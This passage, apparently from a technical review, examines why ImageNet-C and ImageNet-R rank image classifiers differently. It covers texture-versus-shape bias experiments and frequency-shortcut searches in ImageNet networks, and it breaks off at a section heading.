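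Scores also vary between training runs, because two runs of the same recipe produce different networks. The table allows a rough check of this variation, since one model in the adversarial-training series had a budget of zero, which amounts to ordinary training. It differs from the ordinary ResNet-50 by 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and 0.4 on ImageNet-R, and ranks two or three places lower on each.

Sampling error is too small to explain the overall disagreement between the two rankings. Accuracy on ImageNet-R ranges from 30.2% to 46.8% across the 48 models, a spread far larger than that error, and the largest changes in rank are far too big to come from a different draw of images.

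### What the two rankings share

We should expect some agreement, since a stronger network can beat a weaker one on both sets whichever cues it uses. Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs had an average correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on the other benchmarks. They excluded Stylized-ImageNet and an adversarial attack from that average because neither followed the general pattern.

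Calculated from the same table, the rank correlation with ordinary accuracy is 0.77 for ImageNet-C but only 0.52 for ImageNet-R, a difference the average does not show. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that learned without labels. Their accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs had a correlation of 0.99 with their accuracy on two closely related sets, but only about 0.6 with their accuracy on renditions, sketches and a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

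A partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left once ordinary accuracy is held constant. For the 48 models it is

(0.70 − 0.77 × 0.52) / √((1 − 0.77²) × (1 − 0.52²)) ≈ 0.55

So accuracy on clean photographs doesn't fully explain the agreement between the two rankings. For example, the model that combines DeepAugment and AugMix leads both, yet it is slightly less accurate on clean photographs than the ordinary ResNet-50 (75.8% against 76.2%).

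Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, built this adjustment into their definition of robustness. Relative mCE also allows for accuracy on clean photographs, but it does so by subtracting the clean error. Taori and colleagues instead fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted set from its accuracy on the standard one, using networks with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is what remains:

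effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

A model with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training reduced general accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way scored an average of 8.5 points lower on those frames than they would have without it. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and they ask for a gain on both measures.

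Of the 48 models in the table, the one whose rank changes most between the two benchmarks is 41st on ImageNet-C and 12th on ImageNet-R. It is 39th on clean photographs, so its low rank on ImageNet-C is roughly what we would expect from its general accuracy, but its rank on ImageNet-R is surprisingly high.

### Whether gains on corruptions carry over

Taori and colleagues used their measure to test whether robustness to synthetic changes, which an algorithm makes to existing images, predicts robustness to natural ones, which arise when people collect different images. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions, style transfer and adversarial attacks. Gains on synthetic tests often brought little or no gain on natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and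 it failed in some cases. One network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

Hendrycks and colleagues replied with ImageNet-R. Its pictures are natural by Taori and colleagues' definition, since people made and photographed them for their own reasons, yet synthetic augmentations improved accuracy on it. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence that such methods can help with natural shifts.

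"The Many Faces of Robustness" summarises its experiments on four kinds of method in a table that it describes as highly simplified. A plus means there is evidence that the method helps, and a minus means there is either no such evidence or evidence against it. Self-attention here means added modules that help a network relate distant parts of an image, and pretraining means learning from a larger labelled collection first. DeepFashion Remixed consists of photographs of clothes that differ from the training set in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the clothing is hidden.

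| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blurry photographs | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
| Self-attention | + | + | − | − |
| Diverse augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | − | − |

All four methods help on ImageNet-C, but self-attention and pretraining don't help on ImageNet-R. Choosing between methods by ImageNet-C alone would therefore overstate how much those two help on renditions.

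The plus and minus signs don't show how large each effect was. A much deeper network, ResNet-152, lowered the error on ImageNet-R to 58.7%, about as much as AugMix did. Pretraining on roughly ten times as much labelled data lowered it only to 62.8%, and self-attention to 63.2%. The pretraining gain is small but probably real, while the self-attention gain could be due to chance. The minus for pretraining also depends on the data used, because Hendrycks and colleagues saw a large improvement from pretraining on Instagram pictures, which include renditions.

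No method in their table helps on ImageNet-R without also helping on ImageNet-C, but some of the 48 ResNet-50s do better on only ImageNet-R. Compared with the ordinary network, 29 of the other 47 are more accurate on both sets and 6 are less accurate on both. Nine are more accurate on ImageNet-R but less accurate on ImageNet-C: eight from the adversarial-training series and the one trained only on Stylized-ImageNet. Three, all trained mostly without labels, are more accurate on ImageNet-C but less accurate on ImageNet-R. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern by type of training is clear.

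All 12 models in the augmentation group beat the ordinary network on both sets, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues on the disputed point. Results for adversarial training are less consistent. The adversarially trained network in Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but most of those that Gavrikov and Keuper tested did better, so knowing the training method isn't enough to predict whether a model will beat an ordinary one.

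The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do, because "natural" changes are too varied for one test to represent them all. Taori and colleagues' natural tests were new photographs of everyday objects, neighbouring video frames and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. None was a collection of renditions. Augmentation could easily help with drawings but do little for a photograph of a chair from an odd angle. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves found that it did little for clothes seen from new viewpoints.

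### Newer and larger models

The 48-model comparison is well controlled because it holds the architecture and the photographs constant, but this leaves out most of the models now in use. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It estimates what share of its clean accuracy each model lost on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R. The paper doesn't correlate the two rankings, but its tables contain the figures needed to do so.

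Across all 36 models, the Spearman correlation between the two losses is only 0.24. Converting the losses back into accuracies lowers it to about 0.14. For these models, rank on one benchmark is therefore a very weak predictor of rank on the other.

Seventeen of the models, including CLIP and its relatives, were trained on pictures paired with text, mostly from the web. The correlation between losses on corruptions and losses on renditions is 0.76 among these models and 0.96 among the other 19. The image-text models lose far less on renditions than other models with similar losses on corruptions, so the two rankings disagree more when the groups are combined.

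ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R rank BEiT-L and SigLIP-B in opposite orders. BEiT-L, which learned from ImageNet and its larger parent collection, scores about 76% on ImageNet-C and 72% on ImageNet-R. SigLIP-B, which learned from billions of web images with text, scores about 46% on ImageNet-C and 85% on ImageNet-R. The most likely reason for this reversal is that web collections already contain many drawings and toys. No pair among the 48 ResNet-50s reverses by nearly as much.

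The 0.96 also calls for some caution because those 19 models range from 52% to 87% accuracy on clean photographs. When some models are much stronger than others, almost any two tests will rank them similarly.

Even two corruption benchmarks can rank strong models differently. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced a harder set of distortions for models trained on web-scale data and compared it with ImageNet-C on 40 models, all with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.66. This is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 17% of pairs were reversed. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R reverse 18% of pairs among the 33 ResNet-50s without adversarial training. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and the 60% threshold excludes weak models that would rank last on any test. Still, two sets of distorted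 images can reverse about that many pairs without the drawings and toys found in ImageNet-R.

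## How much ImageNet models rely on texture

If ImageNet-R changes how models rank because its drawings and toys lack natural texture, then models must rely on texture, some more than others. The usual evidence that they do is an experiment Geirhos and colleagues published alongside Stylized-ImageNet. Later experiments with a different method suggest that standard networks rely even more on local shape than on texture.

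### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture altogether, reducing objects to black silhouettes or thin outlines. Networks did much worse on these than people did but, as with the silhouettes that Chen and colleagues used, the reason may have been that the pictures looked so unlike photographs. The next experiment therefore kept both cues in the picture and made them disagree:

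1. The experimenters chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, car, bottle and clock. For each they collected ten photographs of objects on a white background and three images of textures, keeping only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
2. They combined the images in pairs by style transfer, taking the layout from one and the surface from the other. The cat with an elephant's skin is one of these pictures.
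3. They made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category.
4. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and did not mention shape or texture.
5. The four networks classified the same pictures, and the experimenters converted each network's 1,000-class output into the 16 categories.

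Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, all convolutional networks. People found it hard to ignore shape. When a separate group was asked to do so and click on the texture, a substantial share of their answers still matched the shape.

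### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported shape and texture answers separately. Their ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture category for 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It chose neither for about 40% of the pictures.

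A network's shape bias can therefore rise even when it recognises hardly any more shapes. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that first learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, and then learned the ImageNet classes. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for a conventionally trained counterpart. Most of this difference came from its giving fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%), since it gave only slightly more shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%).

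Measured reliance on texture also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks averaged 20% shape answers and 30% texture answers when they could choose only from the experiment's own categories. With all 1,000 classes available, the averages fell to 4% and 21%. Shape answers therefore dropped from 40% to 16% of the shape and texture answers combined, although the networks and pictures were the same.

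People may have preferred shape in the original experiment partly because they could not make out some of the textures. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in these pictures, the participants identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time.

### Three objections to the pictures and the icons

Burgert and colleagues object to the design of the experiment on three grounds.

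The "texture" in these style-transfer images also includes colour and pieces of contour, and some of the source images contained whole objects. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so Geirhos and colleagues used photographs of many bottles side by side as the bottle texture, reasoning that a crowd of objects looks like a surface. A network that answers "bottle" may therefore have recognised the neck of a bottle, which is local shape.

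The second concerns the background. Style transfer spreads the texture over the entire picture, whereas the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up evidence from every region receives more evidence for the texture category. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on versions of these pictures with the texture removed from the background. Shape bias, corrected for accuracy, rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as the one produced by training on stylised images. Measured shape bias therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter lays out the picture. The result doesn't settle what the right figure is, because removing the background texture also makes the outline clearer.

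The last objection is that the icons were silhouettes of the 16 objects, so people who were unsure may have matched the outline in the picture to an outline on the screen. The results from the group that tried to answer by texture do not rule this out if that group chose from the same icons.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice is the wrong test. A cue can win a conflict because it is conspicuous, even if the network would manage without it. They instead weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy survived:

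relative accuracy = accuracy with the cue weakened / accuracy on the original photographs

The study weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. It weakened shape by cutting the photograph into square tiles and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the global shape but leaves many parts whole, while a 6 by 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up the parts. The study removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

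They checked these tools on 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture score combined local variation in brightness with the energy in high spatial frequencies, and their shape score combined two measures of how well edges survived. The bilateral filter kept 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. The 6-by-6 shuffle kept all of the texture score and 18% of the shape score. Each tool mainly removes what it is meant to remove, but the shuffle removes 82% of the shape score, while the filter removes only 48% of the texture score.

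The main experiment used 50 photographs in each of the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Twenty people each saw every photograph once, for a fifth of a second, either in its original form or with one of the four alterations. They answered by clicking on a word instead of an icon, or on a button marked "not clear". The networks classified the same images, and an answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above one half.

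| Share of original accuracy kept | Texture weakened | Global shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, and almost three quarters when the shuffle broke up local shape. It still kept more of its accuracy after filtering (84%) than after the 6-by-6 shuffle (36%) when its top answer counted regardless of probability. Breaking up local shape also reduced people's accuracy the most, but by far less than the network's.

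The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard version, but it was trained for longer and with more varied alterations of the photographs. It kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was gone, so convolutional networks do not inherently depend heavily on local shape. Modern training did not help every architecture, however. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%. Of the 12 networks in the study, CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

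### How far the result reaches

Sixteen broad categories are easier to tell apart without texture than ImageNet's 1,000 classes are. A network can distinguish a dog from a truck without the texture of the dog's coat, but it may need that texture to distinguish one terrier from another. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the measurement on all 1,000 classes, the average share of accuracy kept after texture filtering fell to 62%, and after the 6-by-6 shuffle it was 24%. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, but texture mattered much more than one would conclude from the earlier 80% figure. That figure was probably also raised by choosing photographs that were already easy for a network to classify, since such photographs are likely to contain several good cues.

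The tools have limits, several of which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. By their two measures, the bilateral filter leaves nearly half or more of the texture in place, so a network that keeps 80% of its accuracy after filtering may be using the remaining texture.

Shuffling has the opposite problem, because it adds straight seams where unrelated tiles meet. To test the effect of the seams alone, the experimenters drew the seams from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on photographs with seams and 7% on shuffled ones. The seams cause a large part of the drop in score, but scrambling the parts clearly lowers it further.

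Shuffled tiles also resemble some training augmentations. The modern ResNet-50 was trained on photographs with rectangles blanked out or replaced by pieces of other photographs, which creates abrupt straight edges like those between shuffled tiles. Some of its improvement from 28% to 62% may come from training on such edges instead of from using a broader range of cues.

Kim and colleagues raise a different doubt about the suppression measure. They applied several measures to networks whose training should have strengthened their use of shape, and the suppression measure did not show the expected increase. This counts against it only if the training did strengthen the use of shape, which is partly what such measures are meant to establish.

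Their own test uses white outlines of objects that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and scrambled patches of things that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. It scores a network by how high it ranks the correct class among all the classes. By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost exactly balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The result depends partly on which classes they chose, since the outlines and the patches show different objects.

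### A stronger way of removing texture

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, also separated shape from texture, but their results look much more like those of the cue-conflict experiment. They isolated shape by letting colours spread along the edges in a photograph but hardly across them, repeating this 16,384 times until surfaces were nearly flat in colour. They isolated texture by dividing the photograph into 32 irregular cells and filling each with a randomly chosen piece of the same photograph.

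Their ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, classified 98.9% of the original images correctly, 32.6% of the shape versions and 84.8% of the texture versions. This is nearly the reverse of the suppression experiment, where the standard ResNet-50 performed well without texture and badly without local shape.

The strength of the smoothing explains part of the difference. Thousands of rounds of diffusion remove much more texture than one pass of a bilateral filter, and probably also remove some small parts such as eyes and claws. The scrambling method matters just as much. When Heinert and colleagues compared methods across their 43 classifiers, average accuracy was 85% with irregular cells, 69% with an 8-by-8 grid of squares and 34% with diamonds of about the same size as the squares. All three methods break up shape and keep texture within each piece, so a single percentage for "dependence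 on shape" partly reflects how the images were cut up.

Their shape-bias score compares a classifier with the others in the study. If Q_S is its accuracy on the shape versions, Q_T its accuracy on the texture versions, and s and t are the averages of those accuracies over all 43 classifiers, then

score = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

A score above 0.5 means that a classifier leans towards shape more than the group average does, not that it is better with shape than with texture. EVA02, one of the best models, scored 0.581 even though it got 98.8% of the texture versions right and only 92.1% of the shape versions.

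Across the 43 classifiers, this score had a rank correlation of 0.905 with shape bias from the cue-conflict pictures. Two quite different procedures ranked the models in nearly the same order, which is good evidence that shape bias is not just an artifact of style transfer. Plain accuracy on the shape versions had a slightly higher correlation with shape bias, at 0.925. Much of the difference between models on the cue-conflict test therefore seems to come from how well they classify images when texture is missing.

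However, the fact that the two measures rank the classifiers in the same order is little evidence of how much the classifiers rely on texture. The measures could agree on which classifier relies on texture most even if every classifier relied more on local shape.

Heinert and colleagues also averaged each model's accuracy on the shape and texture versions and divided it by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.951 with robustness to changes such as noise, blur and lower contrast, compared with 0.793 for cue-conflict shape bias. The models most robust to corruption tended to be those that stayed accurate with either cue alone. Stronger models tend to do well on all these tests, so the correlation doesn't prove that using both cues causes the robustness.

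### Preference and dependence

The cue-conflict and suppression results are compatible because the first measures preference and the second measures dependence. Preference is which cue a model follows when two cues disagree. Dependence is how much accuracy a model loses when one cue is missing and the others still point to the right answer.

A network can have a shape bias of zero without depending on texture, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class. In a photograph of a cat, the fur contributes three units to "cat", the shape contributes two, and every other class collects at most one. "Cat" still wins if the fur is removed (two to one) or the shape is scrambled (three to one), so the network depends on neither cue. But if the cat is given an elephant's skin, "elephant" collects three units and "cat" two. The network answers "elephant" on every such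 picture, which gives it a shape bias of zero.

Hidden layers of real networks contain shape information that rarely determines the network's answer. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the shape category of cue-conflict pictures from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. The classifier was right 66% of the time, although the network seldom classified the pictures by shape.

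The two results also depend on different definitions of texture and shape. If the bottle texture contains bottle necks, a model that gives the "texture" answer can be responding to local shape. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original experiment may have measured reliance on local shape. That cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet-101 lost two thirds of its accuracy under heavy smoothing that kept the main edges. The evidence best supports the view that standard ImageNet networks depend strongly on small-scale detail, which includes both local shape and texture, and much less on how the parts fit together.

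Doshi and colleagues tested that last point directly with pairs of painted images in which both images are made from the same 16 tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A pair counts as correct only if the model names both images, which it cannot do from the tiles alone. ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, compared with about 1% for guessing. A SigLIP model got 77.8%, though its web training data may have included more paintings.

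### Reading a low ImageNet-R score

A ResNet-50's 78% of texture answers is measured only on images where the texture and shape cues conflict, and only among answers that match one of them. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the ears both indicate "cat", and the 78% doesn't show how the model would answer without the fur. The figure therefore shouldn't be taken as w, the share of images that a texture-reliant classifier decides by texture in the toy model of cue survival.

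Renditions that remove an object's texture usually change its local shape too. A cartoonist who leaves out a dog's coat usually also reduces its eyes to dots and its paws to mittens, and an origami bird has only folds for a beak and feet. A network that relied entirely on local shape could do as badly on these images as one that relied on texture. So a low ImageNet-R score doesn't prove that a network relies on texture, and a higher score after a change in training doesn't show whether the network now relies less on texture or less on local shape.

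Most ImageNet-C corruptions leave an object's parts in place, even when they blur or speckle them. Models' reliance on local shape could therefore cause some of the disagreement between the benchmarks that researchers usually attribute to texture.

Separating the effect of texture from that of shape requires pictures that change one cue at a time. A realistic bronze sculpture of a dog, for example, keeps the shape of the muzzle and ears but replaces the fur with metal. If a network fails on the sculpture but recognises a version edited to have natural fur, texture is the likely cause of the failure. If it recognises the sculpture but not a cartoon dog, the cartoon's altered body parts are a better explanation than texture.

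Reliance on texture may also differ between classes. Burgert and colleagues found that networks depended unusually little on local shape for zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, which all have distinctive patterns. Texture more plausibly explains why a network fails on a bronze zebra than why it fails on a cartoon teapot. So a class-by-class comparison, such as the one that frequency shortcuts make possible, can test the texture explanation more precisely than a model's overall score can.

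## Tracing frequency shortcuts into the test sets

This comparison requires knowing which classes a network can recognise by a shortcut. Wang and colleagues look for shortcuts in the spatial frequencies of images instead of their pixels, because a texture can cover the whole picture rather than a few pixels, as a source tag does. In 2025 they searched four ImageNet networks this way and compared the classes with shortcuts to the rest on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Their results are the most direct evidence that a corruption test set rewards shortcuts, although part of the pattern has a simpler explanation.

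### Removing one frequency at a time

The search uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves that add up to it. For an image 224 pixels wide and high, the result is a 224-by-224 grid called the spectrum. Each entry records how strong one wave is and where its light and dark bands fall. Setting some entries to zero and reversing the transform produces the same image without those waves.

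In 2023, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, examined the entries one at a time. They used ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took a trained network and the images of one class, such as zebra.
2. They deleted a single frequency from all of these images and recorded how much the network's loss rose. Loss is a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right class more probability.
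3. They did the same for every other frequency and ranked the frequencies by the harm that their removal caused.
4. They kept the top 5%. The result is a dominant frequency map, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which frequencies to keep for that class.
5. They deleted everything outside the map from the test images of all ten classes and had the network classify what remained.

The zebra map's true positive rate is the share of filtered zebra images that the network still labels "zebra". Its false positive rate is the share of filtered images from the other nine classes that the network labels "zebra". Wang and colleagues counted a map as a shortcut when both rates were high, because a network that relies on these frequencies to recognize zebras should also label other images "zebra" when they are filtered to the same frequencies. For a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the zebra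 map had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 12%. The container ship map had rates of 54% and 19%. On unfiltered images, the false positive rates for both classes were below 2%.

One of their demonstrations needs no Fourier transform. The network labelled a photograph of a person in zebra-striped clothes "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. When they blended this photograph with one of a horse, at 40% and 60% respectively, its confidence in "zebra" was still 97%, compared with 2% for the horse photograph alone. Stripes were apparently enough for this network to predict "zebra", whatever body they were on.

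Frequency shortcuts are not always textures. A ResNet-18 trained with stylised images, which make texture uninformative, had a shortcut for Siamese cats that Wang and colleagues describe as based on shape. They also made four artificial datasets. In each, one class drew its frequencies from a single band, which ranged from the lowest frequencies in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four. It seems to have used whatever separated the classes most easily, at any scale.

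### ImageNet-SCT

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-SCT ("ShortCut Tests") to find out what such shortcuts do outside ordinary photographs. It has ten classes with 70 pictures each, in seven styles that include cartoons, paintings, sculptures and toys. Each class is related to one in ImageNet-10. Horses replace zebras, which keeps the shape but removes the stripes. Fishing vessels replace container ships, which have similar textures, and tabby cats replace Siamese cats, which have a similar shape. The network keeps its original ten labels, so "zebra" is the correct answer for a horse.

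The ordinary ResNet-18 got 37% of these pictures right on average, but only 2 of the 70 horses. None of the six networks in the study recognised more than 4 horses. Five of the six did better on fishing vessels than they did on average across classes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut can create a false impression of generalisation when the new pictures contain it.

The fishing vessels fit that conclusion, but the other two examples are weaker. Wang and colleagues also list tabby cats among the classes with above-average results, but only one of the six networks scored above average on them, by less than half a percentage point. The horses are an odd test of zebra recognition because they aren't zebras. ImageNet-10 includes the ox, and when a network has to choose between "ox" and "zebra" for a brown animal with hooves, neither label is correct.

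### The hierarchical search

The one-at-a-time method is too slow for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, since each class needs a separate test of every frequency. Wang and colleagues estimate that analysing one ResNet-18 this way on a single graphics card would take 8,500 hours, or 354 days.

It can also miss frequencies that matter jointly. Suppose two neighbouring frequencies both carry the pattern of a wire mesh. Deleting either one does little harm because the other remains, so both rank low, even though the network would fail if both were deleted.

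Their 2025 method, hierarchical frequency shortcut search, tests large groups of frequencies first and then narrows them down:

1. It starts with a sample of training images, as many as the test set contains, and computes their spectra.
2. It divides the spectrum into square patches of 56 by 56 entries, which makes 16 patches. It also uses patches shifted sideways and downwards, so that a boundary is less likely to split a useful group.
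3. It draws 60% of the patches at random, deletes all the other frequencies from the images, and has the network classify the result. This gives a separate loss for every class, so a single trial tests the same mask on all 1,000 classes.
4. It repeats the draw 500 times. For each class it ranks the masks by loss and passes the best ones to the next stage.
5. In the next stage it picks one of the surviving masks, divides it into smaller patches and again draws 60% of them. The patches shrink from 56 entries across to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2.
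6. After six stages, the mask with the lowest loss for a class becomes that class's dominant frequency map.

Each of the six stages keeps 60% of the remaining entries, so the final map contains about 4.7% (0.6⁶) of the spectrum, or roughly 2,300 of its 50,176 entries. The stages use 500, 500, 500, 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 random masks, for a total of 5,500. One complete search takes about 220 hours, which is nearly 40 times faster than the estimate for the older method.

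In symbols, if F is the Fourier transform, x an image and M the map of a class, then

masked image = F⁻¹( F(x) × M )

where the multiplication is entry by entry, so a zero in the map deletes a frequency and a one keeps it.

A random search can miss the best mask, because there are 8,008 ways to choose 10 of 16 patches and the first stage tries 500 masks. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of search size on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, by varying the total number of masks from 15,000 to 70. The search with 70 masks found most of the weak shortcuts but missed many strong ones. They chose a compromise for ImageNet and acknowledge that it may also miss some strong shortcuts.

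Repeated searches on CIFAR-10 also produced somewhat different maps for the same class, but the filtered images looked alike, with similar stripes and surface patterns. A map therefore describes one set of frequencies that is enough for recognition, and other sets may work equally well.

On ImageNet-10, where both methods are practical to run, the new search produced six maps for ResNet-18 with a true positive rate of at least 60%. These were for the airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship. The older method had produced two, for the zebra and the Siamese cat.

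### When a class counts as a shortcut class

The 2025 definition uses only the true positive rate. A class is a shortcut class if

true positive rate on its masked images > t

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A higher threshold selects stronger shortcuts. Changing the definition changes which classes qualify, even with identical results. In the 2023 experiment, the container ship map counted as a shortcut for ResNet-18 and the Siamese cat map did not, because only 4% of the other images turned into Siamese cats. By the true positive rate alone, the Siamese cat (80%) is a strong shortcut and the container ship (54%) falls short of the 60% mark.

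At t = 0.9, "window screen" is the only shortcut class that Wang and colleagues found for ResNet-18. The network recognised 66% of the complete images and 94% of the masked ones. With 50 validation photographs per class, that is 33 photographs before the search removed about 95% of the spectrum and 47 afterwards. ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a transformer, behaved similarly. (A transformer is a type of network that compares all parts of an image with one another.)

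Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies almost entirely on the mesh and has failed to learn anything else about window screens. But the deleted frequencies may instead have contained competing objects. For example, "tabby" is a reasonable label for a photograph of a cat behind a screen, and masking removes much of the cat. In that case, the network has learned to recognize both the mesh and cats, and its mistakes on the complete images are little evidence of what it failed to learn.

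The number of shortcut classes depends heavily on the threshold. The counts below are for maps that keep about 5% of the spectrum. CCT is a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers.

| Model | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

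At t = 0.1, a class counts as having a shortcut when the network recognises more than a tenth of its masked images. That rate is far above chance, but too low to call the frequencies sufficient for the class. If a shortcut has to be enough for most images of a class, t = 0.5 is the natural threshold, and 33 of ResNet-50's 1,000 classes pass it.

### Shortcut classes on the test sets

Wang and colleagues split the classes into shortcut and non-shortcut groups at each threshold and compared the groups' average accuracy on unmasked images. Shortcut classes generally did better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure. On ImageNet-Sketch the two groups had similar accuracy. On ImageNet-R the shortcut classes did worse, although they had done better on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

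They also applied the maps to the other test sets. If a shortcut survives in a new set of images, the networks should still recognise the masked versions. They recognised masked sketches and renditions less often than masked photographs. This comes close to measuring the survival rate of texture in the toy model of cue survival, and it supports the idea that drawings and toys lack the patterns the networks can use in photographs.

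To check the search, they ran it three times on each network with different random draws. The overall pattern on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R was the same each time, so it is unlikely to come from a chance choice of masks. The repetitions don't show how much the pattern would vary between separately trained copies of a network, because all three runs used the same copy.

### Shortcut classes may just be easier

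Wang and colleagues compared classes within a network without changing whether the network uses a shortcut. Classes differ in many ways besides their frequencies.

The most obvious difference is that shortcut classes are easier. Networks recognise them more accurately in clean photographs, so we would expect them to do better on corrupted ones too. Suppose a network recognises 85% of the clean photographs in shortcut classes and 75% in the others, and corruption lowers both figures by 30 points. The shortcut classes still lead by 10 points, but their shortcuts have given them no extra protection. A fairer comparison would match each shortcut class with a non-shortcut class of equal accuracy on clean photographs and then see which loses more accuracy under corruption.

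The way the search selects classes makes this problem worse. A class passes the threshold because the network can still recognise its photographs after 95% of their frequencies are deleted, which is itself a severe corruption. ImageNet-C then corrupts the same validation photographs in other ways. Clear, centred pictures of distinctive objects are likely to remain recognisable after both. The result on ImageNet-V2 helps a little because its photographs are new, but easy classes should stay easy there too.

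Classifiers were also more accurate on shortcut classes under an adversarial attack that changed each pixel by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Wang and colleagues say this is because such small changes barely affect texture. They may be right, but we would also expect higher accuracy in every test made from photographs if these classes were simply easy.

Difficulty can't explain the result on ImageNet-R so simply, because the group of classes that was easier in photographs was the harder one in renditions. The loss of useful texture is a good explanation, and the lower accuracy on masked renditions supports it. The style of the renditions could also contribute. If artists simplify leopards more than teapots, the leopards will lose local shape as well as their spots.

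At high thresholds, the comparison uses few classes. ResNet-50 has 33 at t = 0.5, and if ImageNet-R's 200 classes include a proportional share of them, only about seven are in the test. At t = 0.7, the expected number is one. The strongest example, the window screen, is not in ImageNet-R.

The search measures whether a few frequencies are enough for the network to classify an image correctly. It doesn't show whether those frequencies belong to the object, as mesh belongs to a window screen. In Wang and colleagues' example of the dugong, a grey sea mammal, relying on texture led to correct answers on corrupted photographs but failed on a rendition that people can still recognise, so texture was a shortcut in that case.

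### Masks that suggest the answer

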